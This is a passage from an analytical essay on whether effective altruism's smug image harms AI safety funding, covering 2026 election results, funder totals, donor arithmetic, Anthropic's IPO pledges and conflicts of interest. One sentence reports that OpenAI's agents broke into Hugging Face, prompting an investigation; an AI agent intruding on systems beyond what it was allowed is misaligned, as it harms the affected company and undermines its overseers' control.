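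In November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* argued that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also argued that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Transformer is not a disinterested judge of who won, because Coefficient Giving funds it.

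Transformer also concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That is plausible, since in September the pollster David Shor had ranked AI only 22nd among voters' concerns. This means the safety groups probably did well largely because they backed candidates who were going to win anyway. The results show that the campaign against effective altruism did not stop politicians who favour AI rules from gaining power, but not that voters rejected the attack or that many of them noticed it.

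### Signs inside the movement

Robinson cited attendance at effective altruism's New York conference in mid-October as evidence that the movement was growing again, but AFP did not report how many people came. Many attendees had probably made their plans before the Pentagon's post, and people who go to such a conference already have an opinion of the movement. Searches for its name would be as hard to interpret as they were after FTX collapsed.

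New pledges to Giving What We Can would be a better guide. People make most of them around the end of the year, and the number fell sharply after FTX collapsed. A similar fall from December 2025 to December 2026 would suggest that the campaign had put off people who were close to joining. A rise would support Robinson's claim about curiosity, unless the organisation had also spent more on advertising.

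## Who gives to AI safety and whether image affects them

A few very rich people supply most of AI safety's money, so whether a smug image costs the field money depends mainly on what they and other rich potential donors think of effective altruism. Pledges are a fair guide to how ordinary donors feel about it, but ordinary donors supply very little of the field's money.

### The main funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum post from summer 2026, estimates how much each philanthropic funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

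| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly rich donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
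| Six smaller funds | Various | $29M | $50M |
| Total | | $554M | $1,780M |

The totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the Longview estimate for 2026 doubles the figure for the first six months. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure of $351 million for its own 2025 commitments to technical safety research, security and building up the field. On either figure, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the 2025 total.

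Its share should fall to about 56% in 2026, even though it is giving far more. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025 and twice as much as in 2024. The share from Tallinn's fund has fallen from 6% to under 2%, because he has kept his giving steady while others have multiplied theirs.

Coefficient also no longer depends entirely on Moskovitz and Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than the couple's foundation, more than twice as much as the year before.

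### How many small donors equal one large one

A 10% cut in Coefficient's AI safety giving would have been $40 million in 2025 and would be $100 million in 2026. Dividing those sums by the size of an ordinary gift gives the number of ordinary donors who would have to stop giving to cause the same loss.

| Each donor gives per year | Donors needed to match the cut in 2025 | Donors needed in 2026 |
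|---|---|---|
| $100 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $1,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| $5,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| $10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

AI safety has relatively few small donors. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* counts about 86,000 donors in 2025 across all the organisations that raise money for effective charities, most of which have nothing to do with AI. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts the number of donors to the Emerging Challenges Fund, a Longview fund for catastrophic risks, at about 2,000. If half of those 2,000 stopped giving because they disliked effective altruists, and each had been giving $1,000, the field would lose $1 million, or less than 0.1% of its expected income for 2026.

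So even if the image has put off many ordinary donors, it can't have cost AI safety much money directly. It could still have cost a lot by putting off one billionaire who would have given $100 million a year. If that person met some effective altruists at 25 and disliked them, nobody's accounts would show the lost donations.

Small donors also matter in ways the table doesn't show. American law limits how much one person can give directly to a candidate, so a rich donor can't replace a thousand small ones for a politician who favours AI rules. And when a large donor fails, as FTX did, a group that also has many small donors can at least pay its staff while it looks for another large one.

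### What the public would fund

In early 2025 the Pulse survey also asked 2,773 people how important they thought each of ten causes was, and asked another 2,835 how much they supported charitable donations to each. The questions did not mention effective altruism.

Cancer research and mental health ranked highest on both lists. AI risk was in the lower half for importance in 2024, and its rating did not change reliably in 2025. It did no better on donations. In 2024 farmed animal welfare came last for importance, but people were slightly more willing to donate to it than to AI risk. Global health did better than AI risk, though an estimated 69% of adults would rather support donations to cancer research.

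People on average rated every cause much closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important", so AI safety's low rank doesn't mean they were hostile to it. But the rank does suggest that AI safety would struggle to raise money from the public even if everyone liked effective altruists. So few respondents knew what effective altruism was that its image can't have lowered their ratings by much.

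People ranked nuclear weapons among the most important problems but last as a cause for donations, perhaps because they doubted that a charity could do anything about them. AI risk had no such gap between perceived importance and willingness to donate. People who didn't want to fund work on it mostly seem to have been less worried about it, and they may be more willing now that worry has risen.

Democrats and Republicans gave AI risk similar importance ratings, as they did for cancer research, but climate change scored 8.7 out of 10 among Democrats and 5.8 among Republicans. These ratings predate the White House campaign, and the next wave of Pulse could show whether AI safety is becoming a partisan cause like climate change.

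### Evidence about donors themselves

No charity is known to have tested the same appeal on potential AI safety donors with and without effective altruism's name. A charity with a long enough mailing list could easily run this experiment on small donors. If 2% of people normally respond to an appeal and the name cuts that to 1.5%, the charity would need about 11,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. The experiment wouldn't work on billionaires, because there are too few of them and charities approach each one personally.

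The next best evidence is what donors did after the scandals. *Historical EA funding data* compiles grants from several of the movement's grantmakers, including Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and Tallinn's fund but not FTX's. A commenter calculated from it that, after inflation, funding between 2022 and 2024 fell by 13% for long-term risks, 9% for global health and 23% for animals. Since all three fell, donors had probably not turned against AI safety in particular. The movement may have embarrassed them, or the stock market's fall in 2022 may have left them poorer.

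The post's writer later withdrew the conclusion that total funding was declining, because other donors had been giving more. Moore and Hoeijmakers, in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem MCF 2025 memo*, put the 2024 total for all causes at about $1.2 billion and said Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund had made it less dependent on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. The number of donors grew by about 24% in 2025. Longview, which persuades rich people to fund this kind of work, more than doubled the money it directed that year.

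Rich donors were therefore arriving while the movement's reputation was still poor. Its image didn't drive all of them away, but it could easily have had a smaller effect that was masked by the excitement about AI. If interest in AI alone would have tripled Longview's money and the image held it to a doubling, Longview would still have reported a record year.

Fundraisers could tell us more, because they hear people say no. For *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, Pollard (2026) interviewed several who hope for money from AI companies. Pollard says the movement's ideas are rebounding after FTX in the technology circles where the new money is. The fundraisers talked about practical obstacles. GiveDirectly has been stockpiling phones, at about $15 each, because poor families need one to receive its cash. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose charity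 funds research on the welfare of wild animals, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on any one funder.

None of the people quoted says that a donor found effective altruists smug. But none of them works on AI safety, and a fundraiser who hopes to hear from Anthropic's staff has little reason to tell a reporter about such a complaint. An adviser such as Longview could find out whether this image puts donors off by asking people who decline for their reasons and publishing the answers without names.

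### The money expected from Anthropic

The donors whose opinions may soon matter most work at Anthropic, which filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its seven founders held about $99 billion in stock at the last private price and have pledged to give away 80% of it (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Three weeks after filing, the company sold shares at $83 each, which raised the value of the pledge to $112 billion.

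Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when, how much or to whom they will give. Most of their shares could stay locked up for as long as a year.

Two other sources of money are more certain. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Its employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. At $95 a share, these matches would add $53 billion.

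About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part, so roughly 2,650 people have a say over $76 billion, or about $29 million each. If they gave it away over ten years, the average participant would give $2.9 million a year. At that rate, it would take 35 participants to offset a 10% cut by Coefficient, compared with 100,000 people giving $1,000 each. Most participants will presumably divide their money among several causes. If a tenth of it goes to AI safety, it would take about 350 participants.

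If effective altruism's image substantially reduces donations to AI safety in the next few years, it will probably be by influencing these employees. They know the movement far better than the public does, and some belong to it. Their company's president has called the label outdated, and they have seen the administration use it against the company.

People can reject the effective altruism label and still accept its ideas. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls discussing with Dario Amodei which charitable causes could do the most good, during a car journey when they were doctoral students. Pollard presents this as how they became friends. People who enjoyed that conversation may well fund the causes it led to, even if they don't call themselves effective altruists.

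Anthropic's first gifts look quite different. It has promised $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two organisations that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme. According to the Treasury secretary, at least one founder will also donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children. By Singer's guide-dog argument, the money for the toy programme should have gone elsewhere. These gifts don't show that Anthropic is worried about its image. The White House accuses it of putting foreigners first, which gives it an obvious reason to buy toys for local children, but companies that face no such accusation do the same.

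If the image influences Anthropic's donors, it may change which causes they choose but not how much they give. Once most employees can donate their shares next spring, Daffy, one of the firms that handle their donations, could check this by publishing the percentage of their gifts that goes to AI safety, without naming anyone, and comparing it with the percentage for donors from other technology companies.

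### A windfall that depends on share prices

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Berger compared this to four or five more Gates Foundations. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion. The two estimates can't be treated as independent, because Coefficient cites her work in its announcements. If AI safety attracted 5% of $37 billion, it would receive $1.85 billion a year, slightly more than all its funders together expect to give in 2026.

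This money could also lose most of its value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft reported getting an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% is an expected loss of 8%, close to the 10% cut in the example above. Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI, so the field's old and new donors could all become poorer at the same time. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because AI safety would need less money if AI had stalled.

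As donations grow, each additional dollar also does less good. The Economist reported in August 2026 that the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more, because charities use the cheapest methods first and further donations have to fund more expensive ones. Berger thinks this is good news. Suppose $1 billion saves 200,000 children at $5,000 each, and another $3 billion saves 200,000 more at $15,000 each. Twice as many children survive, even though each of the later dollars does only a third as much good.

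At $15,000 per life, the criticism of ordinary donors would be much weaker. The money Carol Sue Snowden gave to her library and local schools could have saved about 68 people, compared with 185 to 291 at GiveWell's current costs. AI safety would also compare better with malaria nets. A $1 million gift to AI safety would match the nets if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 120 million, rather than the one in 40 million needed now. But AI safety funders presumably fund their best projects first too, and nobody knows how quickly the value of their grants falls as they fund more.

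Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, now limits how much good it can do, and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, the field loses more when a talented researcher stays away because effective altruists seem smug than when a donor does.

### Does the movement fund itself?

In Jacobin, Jacob Davis argues that effective altruism's money mostly maintains "a self-selecting, insular subculture" around the technology industry. He says grants for AI safety pay for conferences, think tanks and fellowships, and the people in them then apply for more grants. He also says that research meant to make AI safe, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model, has done more to improve AI's performance than to control it.

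A funder can pay people who share its beliefs without self-dealing if others benefit from their work, just as cancer charities pay people who believe in curing cancer. A better test is whether people outside the circle want the results, and sometimes they do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient funds, to help investigate. Coefficient has since recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years.

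Davis's worry becomes more serious as grants get bigger and faster. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for a new organisation, its largest AI safety grant so far. It approved a separate $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Speed makes sense if powerful AI is a few years away, but a grantmaker in a hurry will find it easiest to trust people she already knows. Open Philanthropy disclosed its staff's personal ties to OpenAI when it gave OpenAI a grant in 2017. Disclosing such ties for every large grant would let outsiders judge how often the money goes to people the staff already know.

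Jacobin's other example is Caroline Ellison's job at Manifund, a small funder that moved about $6 million in 2025, roughly 1% of AI safety's philanthropic funding. We can't infer anything from her hiring about the other 99%. It may matter more to small donors, because Manifund is one of the few AI safety funders that accept money from the public, and someone deciding whether to send it $500 could reasonably hesitate over Ellison's fraud conviction.

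### Too close to the companies, and too rich

Williams thinks effective altruism is too close to AI companies to stop them, and the new money makes this harder to dismiss. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, its employees' pledges and its matching contributions were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November. If a strict new law cut the share price by 20%, that sum would fall by $29 billion. Charities hoping for some of that money would have a reason to want a weaker law, though they might not admit it even to themselves.

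The OpenAI Foundation is in an even more awkward position because it expects to provide about 14% of AI safety's philanthropic funding in 2026 and owns a large part of a company that the field is supposed to watch. Williams's remedy of putting other people in charge would not remove this conflict of interest, since the foundation did not come out of effective altruism.

Donors can also act against their own investments. Tallinn wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could cost him money if Chen is right about where his wealth is. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it, though the non-profit still gains when the share price rises.

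Torres objects to the wealth itself, and warned in September that Anthropic's listing would bring the movement "billions and billions of dollars". Torres accuses the movement's leaders of preaching modesty while living well. Torres's evidence includes an $18.5 million country house in Oxfordshire that Effective Ventures bought for meetings. It also includes a budget of up to $10 million, according to someone at a publicity firm, to promote a book by William MacAskill, who tells audiences that he gives away half his income.

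At $5,000 per life, $18.5 million would save 3,700 people. The house can be sold again, so buying it didn't really mean that many fewer people saved. But the movement made the guide-dog comparison famous, so it can hardly object when others apply the same reasoning to its own spending. This kind of spending probably contributes more to the movement's smug image than anything members say about charity. We can learn little from it about AI safety, where the largest grants now pay for researchers and computing power.

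Torres also assumes that Anthropic's money will go to effective altruism because the company is "basically an EA organization". The founders haven't chosen their recipients, and Anthropic's first gifts went to Bay Area charities with no connection to the movement.

### Does global health still get more than AI?

eNCA reports that Robinson told AFP that global health "gets much more money than AI". If that is true, Davis must be wrong that the movement mostly funds itself.

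He was right about 2024. GiveWell directed $397 million that year, all of it to global health and development, while Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety.

The evidence for 2025 is mixed. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* estimates that about 50% of the movement's money went to global health and about 30% to catastrophic risks of every kind, up from 20% a year earlier. That supports Robinson, but it is a rough estimate from unpublished data. Going by published figures, global health may have received more than AI safety, but probably not much more. AI safety received about $554 million. GiveWell directed $427 million, and Davis counts about $150 million that Coefficient gave to global health, some of which probably went through GiveWell. Global health therefore received between $427 million and $577 million from GiveWell and Coefficient, plus direct donations to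 charities.

Davis's figures for 2025 are incomplete because they come from a database that collects only what funders publish (Foerster, 2026, *EA Grants Database*). The database shows about $840 million from Coefficient, which says it directed over $1 billion. If the missing $160 million all went to long-term risks, those risks would account for 65% of Coefficient's giving, compared with 58% in Davis's figures. Better data might therefore strengthen his case about Coefficient, but he still leaves out everything that other donors give through GiveWell.

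AI safety has probably overtaken global health in funding in 2026. All AI safety funders together expect to give about $1.78 billion. Coefficient set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, but Reid reports that it had granted only $373.4 million of that by 30 November, barely more than it committed to AI safety in August alone. Even if Coefficient grants the full $1 billion, other donors would have to give nearly $800 million for global health to match AI safety, and GiveWell raised only $415 million from all donors in 2024.

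Robinson could be right again in 2027, because Coefficient has promised $1.5 billion that year for GiveWell's main work and another $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the charity will receive shares from those investments. If they do well, money that Davis would count as the movement funding itself will buy mosquito nets.
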